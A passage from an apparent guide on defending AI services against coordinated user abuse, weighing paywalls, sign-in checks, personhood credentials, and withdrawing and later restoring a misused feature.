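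Charging for access would have priced out many of the curious people who copied the Grok image requests, but some abuse continued after X restricted the feature to paying users. The operator also earns money from the abusers who remain.

Microsoft required people to sign in before using the full version of Bing, and said this identity check discouraged abuse and helped it act against users who broke the rules. As with API customers, a check at sign-up can't stop someone who later steals an account.

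#### Proof of personhood

Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a way to limit the number of accounts per person. A government or another trusted body would issue each person at most one digital credential, which would prove to a service that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are.

Requiring a separate credential for each account would be most useful against operations that use many accounts. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's distillation case would have needed 24,000 credentials. A limit on how many votes count from each user would also be more effective if nobody could open a second account.

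These credentials face serious objections. Poor people might rent theirs out, and at a hypothetical price of $20 each, renting 24,000 would cost $480,000, which a large company could afford. The issuer would gain the power to decide who can take part online, and anyone it wrongly rejected might lose access to many services at once. If several bodies issued credentials, one person might collect more than one. The promised privacy also depends on technology that most users cannot check.

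Even a perfect credential scheme would not stop forty real people from planning an attack together, or thousands from copying one from a screenshot. An operator whose main problem is imitation would be asking every user for a credential that doesn't address that problem.

#### Withdrawing a feature and bringing it back

Withdrawal is the surest way to stop new harm, and often the fastest. It is easier to justify if the operator can switch off one function, such as editing photographs, while the rest of the service continues. The operator still has to remove the harmful outputs already published, including the underlying files, and help anyone those outputs have hurt.

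Before restoring the feature, the team should repeat the attack and its obvious variations on a private copy, and check that ordinary requests still work. It can then go back through the launch stages, starting with private answers and a low limit. Some campaigners will count the shutdown as a victory and try for another, so the team should have as many staff on duty in the first days after the feature returns as it did for the original launch.
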